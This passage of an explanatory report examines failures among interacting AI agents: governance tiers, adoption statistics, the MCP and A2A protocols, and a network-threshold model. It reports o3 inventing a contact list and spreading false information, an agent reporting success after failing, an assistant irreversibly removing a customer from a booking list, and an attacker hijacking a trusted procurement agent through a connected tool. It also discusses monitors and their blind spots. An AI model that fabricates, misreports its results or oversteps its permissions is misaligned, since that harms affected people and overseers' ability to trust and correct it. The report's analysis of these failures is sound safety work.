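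That is still a high probability for a disaster on this scale, but Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists often give higher estimates for extreme events than skilled forecasters do. People who agree to take part in a survey about AI risk may also be unusually worried about it. The experts weren't asked whether failures would happen faster than people could learn from them, so someone who expected decades of slow price collusion could have given the same rating as someone who feared a sudden collapse.

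The ranking also depends on treating the risks as separate. One expert called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own", and Saeri and colleagues published the comment partly because it reflected a pattern in several experts' answers. If a group of agents carried out a cyberattack together, for instance, an expert might count the harm under cyberattacks, which ranked near the top. Multi-agent risks would then rank lower than their importance warrants.

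The same expert thought that transparency and proper controls on deployed systems could deal with such dangers. This is plausible for cyberattacks, where the harmful aim exists before the agents interact, but less so for the late servers, where neither agent had one.

Another expert on the panel worried that society would depend so heavily on millions of interacting agents that nobody could "just turn it off" to diagnose a problem. Narayanan and Kapoor expect fixes to arrive before that much depends on the agents. If they are wrong, investigators would have to look for the cause while the agents kept running, so learning from a failure would take longer just when society was most exposed to failures.

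## The case that time helps only if institutions use it

Slow adoption limits how fast exposure grows, but it doesn't make anyone look for failures or repair them. A third position is therefore that the extra years help only if people use them. Whether people learn anything depends on who can see a failure and who has the power to fix it. Good institutions shorten the time it takes to find a failure, learn from it and fix it. If nobody completes those steps, slow adoption only postpones the harm.

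Reid and colleagues give this position its most detailed support in their August 2026 framework. For each kind of failure, they ask who is in a position to act, and they conclude that for some failures no one is. They don't predict how fast agents will spread.

### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort uses of agents by the minimum set of rules that binds every agent involved. Under singular governance, one organisation runs all the agents, as when an insurer's agents pass a claim to one another. Under federated governance, several organisations run their own agents under shared rules, which they negotiate or accept from a marketplace. In open environments, agents interact with unfamiliar agents on the internet and no central authority covers them all, although some owners may voluntarily adopt common standards.

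An organisation moves between tiers by deciding where to use its agents, however capable they are. It can also move by accident. For example, a shop may build a customer-service agent for human customers and test it on humans. If a customer then sends her own agent to ask for a refund, the shop is dealing with an agent that it does not control and has not tested.

### One wrong price in three settings

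Suppose a printer cartridge costs $30, and a catalogue agent sends "30" to a sales agent. The sales agent takes this as the price of a box of ten and sells the box for $30.

If one wholesaler runs both agents, the sales agent may well miss the mistake. In a study by Barrak that Reid and colleagues cite, agents later in a chain corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. But the wholesaler takes in $270 too little on every box, so its accountants should soon notice. Its engineers can read both agents' logs, and one manager can order the fix, which is a standard form with separate fields for price and number of items. Reid and colleagues call this a structured handoff and rate it among the most valuable technical controls.

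Now suppose a manufacturer runs the catalogue agent and a shop runs the sales agent, both in an online marketplace. The shop sells boxes for $40 and then receives an invoice for $300 a box. The manufacturer sees only a welcome rise in orders, so the shop has to notice the problem. But the shop can't read the manufacturer's logs or dictate how manufacturers state their prices. The marketplace can require both companies to keep signed records that investigators can combine, and it can define "price" for every seller. It can also impose a cooling-off period that gives the shop time to cancel.

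The marketplace's fix would help more companies than the wholesaler's, because a new definition would protect every shop that trades there. The wholesaler repaired only one pair of agents, and other wholesalers with the same fault learned nothing. Crossing a company boundary therefore needn't slow learning if somebody runs the shared rules well. Reid and colleagues suggest these rules should require members to report incidents, because otherwise each company may have to discover the same failure for itself.

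In an open environment, the shop's agent might get the figure from a price-comparison tool in a public directory that hundreds of other shops' agents also use. Each shop can notice its own losses, but it can't easily tell an honest mistake from fraud. The agent that made the tool may have no identifiable owner, or may return under a new name. A shop can stop using the tool and cap its agent's spending, but it can't protect the other shops. Reid and colleagues imagine a comparison service much like this one, with no review board to remove it. They acknowledge that no one has yet seen agents reshape public infrastructure on a large scale.

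In an invented example, the learning loop takes two months at the wholesaler, six in the marketplace and 24 on the open internet, and exposure doubles every 12 months in all three. Before the fix is in place, exposure grows by 12% at the wholesaler and 41% in the marketplace, and quadruples on the open internet.

Even people who can see a failure and have the power to stop it may be slow to act. The organisers of the AI Village could remove any agent, but they didn't ban o3, which had invented the contact list, until it had spread false information for months. The Village is an experiment in what agents do when left to run, so its organisers had some reason to be patient. A company losing money might have acted sooner.

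### Four practices under strain

Reid and colleagues examine four practices that organisations need in every tier, and each supports a different part of the learning loop.

People notice failures through oversight, which means keeping agents' activity visible enough for a responsible person to understand it and step in. Agents can produce more decisions than reviewers can check, and people who face a constant stream of requests start to approve them by reflex. Automatic alarms may not help, because agents often fail without triggering one. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) contrasts a crashed program, which produces an error signal, with an agent that returns the code for success even though its plan has failed. Reid and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the requests to measure how many the reviewers catch, and slowing the agents when reviewers fall behind. Even a company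 that oversees its own agents perfectly can miss a pattern that is visible only in the whole market.

Attribution means establishing which agents caused an outcome and who is responsible for them. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) cites research in which tracing failures afterwards identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time. Investigators may also find the agent but not the person responsible for it, for instance because several people's agents share a login. Reid and colleagues think a company can solve this second problem internally with existing technology. On the open internet, no widely trusted body issues identities to agents.

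Authorisation means ensuring that each agent acts within the authority someone has given it. Suppose an agent without permission to issue refunds asks an agent with that permission to issue one. The second agent may comply because it assumes somebody approved the request, which security specialists call a "confused deputy" failure. Poor authorisation can also undermine a fix. If the sales agent had started other agents to handle individual customers, they could keep selling underpriced cartridges after the wholesaler shut down the sales agent. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that shutting down an agent also stop any agents it started, and that every agent have a time limit.

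Evaluation means testing whether a system is fit for its purpose, both before release and during use. Reid and colleagues recommend assembling all the agents in a controlled setting and deliberately corrupting messages or removing an agent to see whether the system contains the damage. Companies that share a marketplace would have to do this together. Even a company that tested thoroughly while agents were few would have to keep testing, because results go out of date. A booking agent that did well among a handful of others may be competing with dozens six months later.

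### Deliberate slowness

Six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) recommend adopting AI agents deliberately slowly. Their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them unrestricted access. Organisations should start with a narrow range of permitted actions, widen it as the evidence allows, and reduce an agent's autonomy again after failures. Until standards and testing methods mature, the guidance recommends prioritising resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency. It also says that a company may do better to abolish some repetitive tasks than to give them to an agent.

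Narayanan and Kapoor expect obstacles such as unreliable agents and old habits to slow adoption. The agencies want organisations to adopt agents gradually by choice and to use each stage to decide the next. A company that only waits a year learns just from others, while one that follows the guidance also learns from its own small trials.

The guidance is only advice, however, and some organisations had evidently not waited for it, since its first sentence states that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. It is also hard to tell which tasks are low-risk. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a procurement agent has broad access to a company's finances and contracts, and other agents trust it. An attacker takes over a low-risk tool connected to this agent and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted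 agent carried out every action. A review of the tool alone could have missed the danger, which came from the tool's connection to the agent.

### Catching failures as they happen

Cautious deployment mainly lengthens the time between incidents. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a proposal from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, addresses what happens during an incident. Its co-authors include staff from OpenAI and Microsoft. Real-time failure detection means automated monitoring that follows an agent's behavior as it happens, flags anything unusual, and either halts the agent or alerts a person. In a July follow-up to the Five Eyes guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also suggested live monitoring and ways to halt agents.

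Partnership on AI proposes three factors for deciding how much monitoring an agent needs: how serious its failures could be, whether anyone can undo them, and what its design enables it to do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions. Reversibility can matter even in scheduling, which Partnership on AI lists as a low-stakes task. In August, GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) described an assistant that altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes too far ahead. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the change.

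A monitor could check each cartridge offer before it went out and hold any price that had fallen by 90% overnight, but somebody would have to think of that rule beforehand. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes software that checks whether the result of an agent's action breaks a stated rule and then offers the agent ways to recover. The software helped models from three providers, mainly where a fault stopped the agent from finishing its task. Faults outside the stated rules remained an unsolved problem. Such monitors could easily miss the cartridge failure, because nothing would stop the sale from going through.

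Another option is to have one agent monitor another, but Rabanser and colleagues point out that the monitor would be unreliable in the same ways. They also propose databases of agent failures, modelled on aviation's reporting system, so that organisations can learn from each other. Each company could then add rules to its monitor based on other companies' failures. Real-time detection alone may stop an incident at one company while the same fault continues elsewhere.

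Cost is another obstacle. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring agents can cost about as much as running them, and that a badly tuned system may overwhelm its operators with alarms. It leaves open whether market pressure and government policy will persuade companies to pay for monitoring.

### Whether the institutions would come in time

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that firms and regulators build such institutions once losses give them a reason to, and there are early signs of this. Reid and colleagues mention a 2025 trial by Swift, the international payments network, in which 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns but not customer data. In January 2026 Mastercard launched a service in Australia that tells merchants and banks when an agent, rather than the cardholder, has made a purchase. Many companies' risk assessors also won't approve agents whose behavior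 they can't predict, so many agents never get beyond trials.

In payments, however, the companies that lose money from a failure can often prevent it, whereas price collusion benefits the companies that could stop it. Reid and colleagues cite work by Assad and others on German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms, which were simpler than today's agents. In local markets with two or three stations, profit margins rose by about 36%, although the algorithms couldn't communicate directly. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some harms need regulation, so they disagree with the third position mostly about how much to build before the losses appear.

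Those who expect failures to come faster than people can learn from them would answer that institutions built in response to losses come too late. Reid and colleagues partly agree, arguing that shared monitoring and circuit breakers are cheaper to set up early and may become impossible to add once agents operate in large numbers. No single company can halt a failure that is spreading across several platforms, and no standards body has brought the platforms together to arrange a joint halt. It is also unclear whether the law would protect a platform that stopped everyone's business. If a serious failure came first, the companies would have to settle these questions while it was spreading.

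The claim that late repairs may be impossible is a judgement, and one of Reid and colleagues' examples counts against it. They want agents to have something like Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues the certificates browsers use to check a website's identity and encrypt the connection. Let's Encrypt started issuing certificates in 2015, more than twenty years after the web opened to the public, and still became almost universal. But each website that adopted a certificate gained some protection immediately, whatever other sites did. A circuit breaker across platforms does little until most of them have joined, so it would be much harder to add late.

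## How fast agents are being adopted and how much they do alone

Institutions have more time to prepare if exposure grows slowly. Nobody measures exposure itself, but there is evidence about the number of users, intensity of use, autonomy and links, which are growing at very different rates.

### How many firms use AI

The best official figures come from the US Census Bureau, which sends a survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% of firms reported using AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025 the figure was about 10%, as Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment*. At that rate the share doubles about every 17 months.

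In November 2025 the bureau replaced "in producing goods or services" with "in any of its business functions", which also covers work such as marketing and bookkeeping. The share jumped to about 17%, although firms had probably changed little, so joining the two series shows a surge that comes mostly from the new wording. In a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) found that the reported figure rose by 159% for manufacturers but by 47% for professional services such as law and accounting.

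The share of firms answering yes to the new question rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a summary of the bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied. At that rate it would double in about 21 months. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) describes how President Trump then ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", a name the bureau has used in its question since 19 October. In the next results, the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9% and the share answering yes slipped to 24.2%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Nobody has established that the new name caused the rise in "do not know" answers, but the change in wording makes a small change in the yes answers hard to interpret.

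A share of firms also gives a bakery with four employees the same weight as a bank. Allen notes that 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, while firms with at least 250 make up less than 1% of firms but employ 56% of workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26 and that those firms accounted for 32% of employment. Exposure probably follows the employment figure more closely, because large firms have more work to delegate and deal with more companies. Willison's averages of the bureau's data show AI use among firms with at least 250 employees rising from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

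There is less official data for Europe. About 15% of people used AI at work in 2025, according to figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, cited by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa in *Парадоксът на 2026* ("The 2026 paradox"). Eurostat had not yet published figures for 2026, so these don't show how fast use is growing.

### What counts as an agent

None of these figures is specifically about agents. Until October 2026, the Census Bureau's question listed both "virtual agents" and voice recognition as examples of AI, so a firm that used AI only for dictation could answer yes.

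The consultancy McKinsey did ask about agents, which it defined as AI systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 1,719 people surveyed in May and June. Among organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% were scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At that rate, the share would also double in about 21 months. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

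The share of large organisations with no agents barely changed, falling from 30% to 27%, so most of the growth came from organisations that had already been experimenting with agents or running pilots. Exposure can therefore rise without many new adopters. But even the organisations that were scaling agents often did so in only a few areas. IT was the most common area, and only 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents there.

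McKinsey's survey is better evidence that AI use is growing than of how common it is. Nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI, whereas the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of US firms at 19.8% in early May. The two surveys cover different countries and ask different questions, but such a wide gap suggests that McKinsey reached unusually large or enthusiastic organisations. McKinsey also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells advice about AI.

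Adoption figures depend heavily on what people mean by "agent". The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses that had completed the bank's training programme. In 2026, 86% of them used AI but only 18% used "agentic AI". Yet 54% used AI features in their existing software, a category that included QuickBooks AI Agents. A shop owner whose bookkeeping program now contains an agent might not think of herself as using one.

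Companies that sell agents tend to report higher numbers. Techzine's *Everyone works with AI agents, but who controls the agents?* describes a survey by Salesforce and Deloitte in which the average company with more than 1,000 employees had 12 agents and expected 20 by 2027. Salesforce sells both agents and software to connect them, and the article doesn't define an agent. Reid and colleagues count only systems that work in a repeating loop, while Anthropic, in its research, counts any AI system with tools that let it act. An insurer's chatbot that looks up a policy once and answers a customer would be an agent under Anthropic's definition but not under Reid and colleagues'.

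### How heavily people use it

More Americans use AI at work, but in the year to November 2025 the typical user didn't use it more often. Allen cites a survey of individuals in which the share of workers who used generative AI in their jobs rose from 31% to 41%, and the share who used it daily rose from 9% to 12%. About 29% of users were therefore daily users in both years. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, who used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

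Software developers use agents much more heavily. In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic reported that people who used its coding agent, Claude Code, spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. The share of projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, that showed coding agent activity more than doubled between late 2025 and June 2026, which implies a doubling time of about eight months or less. This share partly measures how many people use agents, but each project is also a place where one agent may build on another's work.

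Hours of human use also understate what agents do. In a sample of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, each user prompt set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Prompts from people who knew the subject well set off about 12 actions, compared with five for novices. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software, such as deploying or monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%, and a mistake in a program that is already running can affect people who never chose to use an agent.

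Anthropic left out sessions in which nobody typed instructions while the agent worked, though it described them as a substantial share of activity. Agents probably act most independently in these sessions.

### How often a human is involved

The most direct evidence on autonomy is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). For part of the study, Anthropic examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the service that lets other companies build products on Claude. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending an email. Anthropic's own model classified each call by field, risk and human involvement.

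Almost half the calls were in software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few percent. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible.

These figures suggest that most users were still cautious, but the 73% is an upper bound. Anthropic's staff checked the model's classifications and found that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The share was 67% for calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest. But Anthropic couldn't observe everything its customers did, so a human may have later reviewed the work of some agents that appeared to act alone.

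The sample also counts actions rather than agents, so a coding agent that edits files 500 times has 500 times the weight of an agent that makes one payment. This may partly explain why software dominates the figures. It may also make agents look safer than they are, because file edits are usually easy to reverse.

For interaction failures, a more serious problem is that Anthropic assessed each action in isolation. It used a model to score each action's risk from 1 to 10, and a group of actions in which agents traded cryptocurrency on their own averaged only 2.2. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. One trade or price change may be harmless, but price collusion consists of many price changes. Anthropic usually couldn't tell which calls belonged to the same agent's session, let alone which agents were affecting each other.

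### How long agents work between check-ins

Anthropic had fuller data from Claude Code, where it could follow whole sessions. It measured the length of each turn, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months.

The longest turns did get longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, so by January one turn in a thousand lasted at least 45 minutes. That rate of growth is equivalent to doubling about every three and a half months. The figure fell slightly after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that new users and a return from holiday projects to narrower work tasks may explain the fall.

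Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, since a faster model can do the same work in less time. Approval settings are a more direct measure. By default, Claude Code users had to approve each action, but they could let it proceed automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. Anthropic concludes that they had switched from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That works well if users can see the trouble on their own screens. It wouldn't have helped the buyer of the forty servers, because her agent appeared to be doing exactly what she had asked.

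The rise with experience may partly reflect who keeps using the product, since people who reach 750 sessions may have trusted agents more from the start. But if experience does make people more trusting, rapid growth in the number of users can hide the change. Suppose newcomers approve automatically in 20% of sessions and experienced users in 40%. If each group accounts for half of all sessions, the average is 30%. If the newcomers then gain experience and nobody else joins, the average rises to 40%.

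Anthropic's June study of Claude Code looked at who made the decisions instead of repeating these measurements. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. This division gives users control over the goal, but in a negotiation with another agent, the meaning of "delivery" might well be one of the details they leave to their own agent.

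### Deployment overhang

Anthropic argues from its data that users give models less autonomy than the models could handle, a gap called a deployment overhang. One piece of evidence is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly instead of jumping with each new model release. This suggests that users were learning to delegate more to models they already had, though product improvements may also have contributed.

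Anthropic also compares the longest turns, about 42 minutes, with an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable. METR's figure is how long a person would need, while a model might finish the same task in minutes.

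The comparison therefore can't show how large the overhang is. A 50% success rate also doesn't mean that a model is ready to work alone. Rabanser and colleagues would say that users have good reason to hold back while agents fail unpredictably. AI companies also have a commercial interest in the idea that customers are underusing their products. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and OpenAI have made similar arguments.

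Still, even a modest overhang matters, because autonomy can then rise without new buyers or new models. Suppose 1,000 companies each have an agent that makes 100 purchases a month, and 20% of those purchases, or 20,000, go through without human approval. If the software supplier changes the default so that 80% go through without approval, the number rises to 80,000 in the month of the update. Adding companies would take three and a half years to produce the same increase if their number doubled every 21 months.

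Narayanan and Kapoor could cite the same overhang as evidence for their view, since it means people have held back from using capabilities already available to them. They would be right about the past, but people may have held back because of habits and default settings, and a supplier can change a default much faster than a factory owner could rebuild a plant around electric motors.

### How many agents are linked

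Links between agents are the least well measured. Reid and colleagues found that few companies had deliberately connected their agents by mid-2026. They based this on consultations with people from marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups that supply agents, and they name only ten people as advisers on industry practice. Their account helps describe how companies work, but it can't give a reliable percentage of companies that have connected their agents.

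The companies mostly used agents in two ways. Some gave employees agents for tasks such as coding or research, where a person or an automatic test could check the result. Others had agents answer customers or process documents within strict limits. When one of these customer-service or document agents passed a query to a specialist agent, it usually handed over the whole context and only one agent was active at a time, so misunderstandings were unlikely.

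Coding and private use were exceptions. Some coding agents start other agents to work on parts of a task in parallel. Private users can connect an agent to the internet without anyone's permission, whereas a company's risk department can stop an employee from doing so. Reid and colleagues report that private users' agents were starting to appear as customers of services built for humans.

The survey that Techzine describes doesn't show that agents commonly interact with each other. It found that only half of companies' agents work in a "silo", but Techzine uses that word for an agent that receives no information from outside systems. An agent that reads a company's sales database is therefore not in a silo, even if it has never exchanged a message with another agent. Downloads of the software that connects agents are also a poor measure of interaction, because developers can download it without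 connecting any agents.

### Which figures support "gradual"

The doubling times below assume that each trend continues at the same rate, which it may not. They are most useful for comparing the measures.

| Measure | Evidence | Change | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | US firms using any AI (Kent Applied, from Census data) | 17.3% to 24.6% in 11 months | About 21 months |
| Users | Large organisations scaling agents (Tinkoff and colleagues) | 27% to 40% in a year | About 21 months |
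| Users | Smaller organisations scaling agents (Tinkoff and colleagues) | Flat at 22% | No growth |
| Intensity | Daily users as a share of workers who use generative AI (from Allen) | About 29% in both years | No growth |
| Intensity | GitHub projects with coding agent activity (Anthropic) | More than doubled since late 2025 | 8 months or less |
| Autonomy | Median Claude Code turn (Anthropic) | Stable at about 45 seconds | No growth |
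| Autonomy | Longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns (Anthropic) | Under 25 to over 45 minutes, then a slight fall | About 3.5 months until January |
| Links | Deliberate connections between agents (Reid and colleagues) | Rare in mid-2026 | Unknown |

The broadest and most trustworthy data suggests that adoption is gradual. If exposure grew only as fast as the share of US firms using AI, it would increase by about half during a twelve-month learning loop, and most lessons would still be useful when they arrived.

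In software development, exposure would nearly triple over the same twelve months if it grew as fast as agent activity on GitHub, and would grow more if users also approved more actions automatically. But learning from failures may take less time there, because programmers can run code to see whether it works and can usually undo a bad change. Anthropic suggests that trust may develop more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking an agent's work takes more effort. So far, agents have spread fastest where many mistakes are relatively easy to find, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

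Their claim that AI spreads most slowly where errors are costly is harder to confirm. In May, 33.9% of US finance and insurance firms used AI, compared with about 14% of retailers. Use in health care and social assistance rose from 18.1% to 27.6% between November 2025 and October 2026, faster than in the economy as a whole. As in the survey of doctors, this growth may reflect note-taking more than diagnosis. Answers to the Census Bureau's main question don't separate the two uses or show when a firm creates new links between agents it already uses.

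## Shared agent protocols as a route to abrupt interconnection

Few companies had deliberately connected their agents by mid-2026, but agent protocols are making this much easier. These protocols are shared technical standards that let agents reach tools or other agents without custom-built connections. Two are now dominant. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, connects agents to each other. If the number of links between agents rises suddenly, these protocols are a likely cause.

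### From a request to a result

Suppose an employee asks her company's assistant for last month's orders. *MCPGuard* (2026), a study of faults in MCP software, calls the assistant program the host. The orders are in a database behind an MCP server, a program that offers tools in a standard format. The host runs a separate client, or connector, for each server it uses. The exchange then goes as follows:

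1. The client asks the server what tools it offers, and the server returns a list with descriptions.
2. The host's language model picks a tool, such as "search orders", and fills in the dates.
3. The client sends this request to the server.
4. The server runs the search and returns the result.
5. The host adds the result to the text the model is working from, and the model either answers the employee or uses another tool.

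Because the format is the same everywhere, a company can build one server and use it with Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini.

A2A has a different starting point, because an agent first has to find out what another agent can do. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, describe the process in five steps. In the purchase of the forty servers, it would work like this:

1. The buyer gives her agent the task and the web addresses of some suppliers.
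2. Her agent asks each supplier for its agent card, a file at a standard location on the supplier's website that describes the selling agent, its skills and how to reach it.
3. Each supplier's site returns the card, and the buying agent's language model reads the text.
4. The model decides which selling agent to use.
5. The buying agent sends that agent a task. The selling agent carries it out and returns the result.

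*Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026), a study of risks in these protocols, notes that later agents may use the result of an exchange or pass it on. This is useful when the result is right, but it also means a mistake can reach agents that had no part in the original exchange.

The two protocols often work together. AI Central's *Protocols in Production* describes a customer-support agent that uses MCP to look up a customer's history and A2A to hand the case to a billing agent, which then uses MCP to reach a payment system. The line between the protocols is also blurring, so some links between agents will look like ordinary tool use. At a conference in September 2026, MCP's co-creator David Soria Parra described asking an agent behind an MCP server to do a long job and return the result, according to ITmedia's *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない 共同開発者が語ったこれまでとこれから*.

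Payment protocols let agents spend money. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), for example, handles authorisation when a shopping agent buys from a merchant's agent.

Neither MCP nor A2A defines what words mean. Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026) notes that an agent card describes each skill only with names, tags and examples. Two agents could follow the protocol correctly and still disagree about what "delivery" means.

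### The price of one more link

The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, now looks after both protocols. Before A2A, according to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), engineers had to write separate code for each pair of agents built with different software. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n agents, so connecting 1,000 agents that all use different software would take 499,500 custom connections. With a shared standard, each agent needs only one implementation, or 1,000 in total.

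This comparison exaggerates the saving, since nobody wants to connect every pair. If each agent needs ten partners, engineers would have to build 5,000 custom connections without the standard. The standard cuts that work to a fifth, which is useful but not revolutionary.

A shared protocol mainly reduces the work of adding more links. Once a company's agent supports A2A, connecting it to each additional partner takes almost no engineering. Microsoft's *A2A v1 Is Here* (2026) describes connecting a procurement agent to another team's compliance agent with a few lines of code, after which a third team can add a fraud-detection agent in the same way. An agent can also choose a new partner during a task without a person reviewing the choice. The number of links can then grow as fast as agents find useful new partners.

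Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that engineering is not the only obstacle to connecting agents. A bank still has to decide which outside agents to trust, negotiate contracts and set permissions, and a shared protocol does little to speed up the legal work. This is a good reason to expect banks to link their agents more slowly than hobbyists do. The argument is weaker where a platform has already made those decisions for all its users.

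### A threshold in the number of links

The number of agents that one failure can reach may jump even if links between agents increase steadily. The simplest model that shows this starts with a very large number of unconnected agents and adds links between random pairs. Let c be the average number of links per agent. Two agents are in the same group if a chain of links joins them, and S is the share of all agents in the largest group.

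An agent is outside the largest group only if none of its links leads there. On average it has cS links to agents in that group, and the probability that it has none is e^(−cS). This probability must equal the share of agents outside the group, 1 − S, so

S = 1 − e^(−cS)

Up to c = 1, the only solution is S = 0, so even the largest group contains a negligible share of the agents. Above c = 1, a second solution appears and rises steeply as c increases. The table shows what happens if agents start with an average of half a link each and that average doubles every 12 months.

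| Month | Average links per agent (c) | Share of agents in the largest group (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | Near zero |
| 12 | 1.0 | Near zero |
| 14 | 1.1 | 18% |
| 19 | 1.5 | 58% |
| 24 | 2.0 | 80% |

The number of links doubles in the first year, and the network is still fragmented. The number of links doubles again in the second year, and four fifths of the agents can now reach each other.

Suppose there are a million agents, and a fault that can cross any link starts at one of them. If it starts at month 0, it reaches two agents on average, including the first. If it starts at month 24, it has an 80% chance of reaching about 800,000. Two years of experience with small failures would have given the owners little idea that one this large was now possible.

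As in the bankruptcy example, faults would spread further on average as the threshold approached, which would give some warning. But measuring this would require a map of the links between companies, and each company can see only its own links.

### Hubs, permissions and dead links

Real agent networks differ from this model in ways that can make a widespread failure either easier or harder.

Hubs make it easier for a large connected group to form with few links. Suppose 1,000 agents have 500 links between them, an average of one link per agent. Those links could join the agents in separate pairs, or they could all run to a single agent and create a group of 501. One bad source can therefore reach half the network even when the average number of links is low. A popular price-comparison tool could be a hub of this kind, and so could Moltbook, a social network for agents.

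The hosting of MCP servers is concentrated. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) sampled 179 server addresses from two public registries and found that the internet company Cloudflare hosted 85.5% of the reachable servers. An outage at a shared host could cut off many agents at once, although sharing a host doesn't by itself cause a false price to spread from one server to another.

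A widespread failure is less likely when permissions limit what agents can do or when some links carry only harmless requests. An agent that asks another for the weather, for example, is unlikely to pass on a mistaken payment. If a fault crosses each link with probability p, the c in the formula becomes pc. Because p depends on the fault, so does the threshold. A false bankruptcy report might spread widely through a network in which spending limits stop a bad payment at the first agent.

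Companies also tend to connect their own agents first. An insurer could give each of its agents twenty partners without connecting any agent to another firm. For a failure that passes easily inside a company, it makes more sense to treat each company as a single point and count only the links between companies. If those links are random, the threshold is an average of only one per company.

Links also disappear. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that the share of remote MCP servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. *Exposed by Design* (2026) scanned the internet repeatedly in July 2026 and found that 41.6% of confirmed servers were gone within three days, though many of the servers that disappeared may have been experiments. Counting every connection ever made would greatly overstate c, although a false claim can remain in an agent's memory after the link that carried it is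 gone.

### What the adoption figures count

The main technology companies quickly settled on the same standards. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) reports that the company gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, eleven weeks after announcing it. IBM merged its competing protocol into A2A that August. In December, Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation. A2A reached its first stable release, version 1.0, in March 2026 and joined the same foundation in August.

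More than 150 organisations supported A2A by April 2026, up from more than 50 a year earlier, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). A week later Google put the number of supporting technology companies at "over 100". Both figures count supporters, and a company can support the standard without connecting its agents to those of other companies.

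People often quote 97 million monthly downloads for MCP's software development kits (SDKs), packages of code that developers use to add the protocol to their programs. The figure dates from December 2025, when it appeared in Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*. AI Central later gave it as the total for February 2026, and Jones, in the Agentic AI Foundation slides *MCP is Growing Up*, dated it to March.

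Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) later reported more than 400 million monthly downloads in July. Diario TI's *Los servidores MCP ya pueden entregar a Claude instrucciones de uso propias* put the total above 700 million by late November, but notes that nobody has independently verified Anthropic's figure. Downloads therefore rose about sevenfold in under a year, doubling roughly every four months. The December figure covered only two programming languages, so some of the increase may come from a broader count. Automated systems also download the same package each time they test a program, so one busy project can add thousands of downloads without creating a link.

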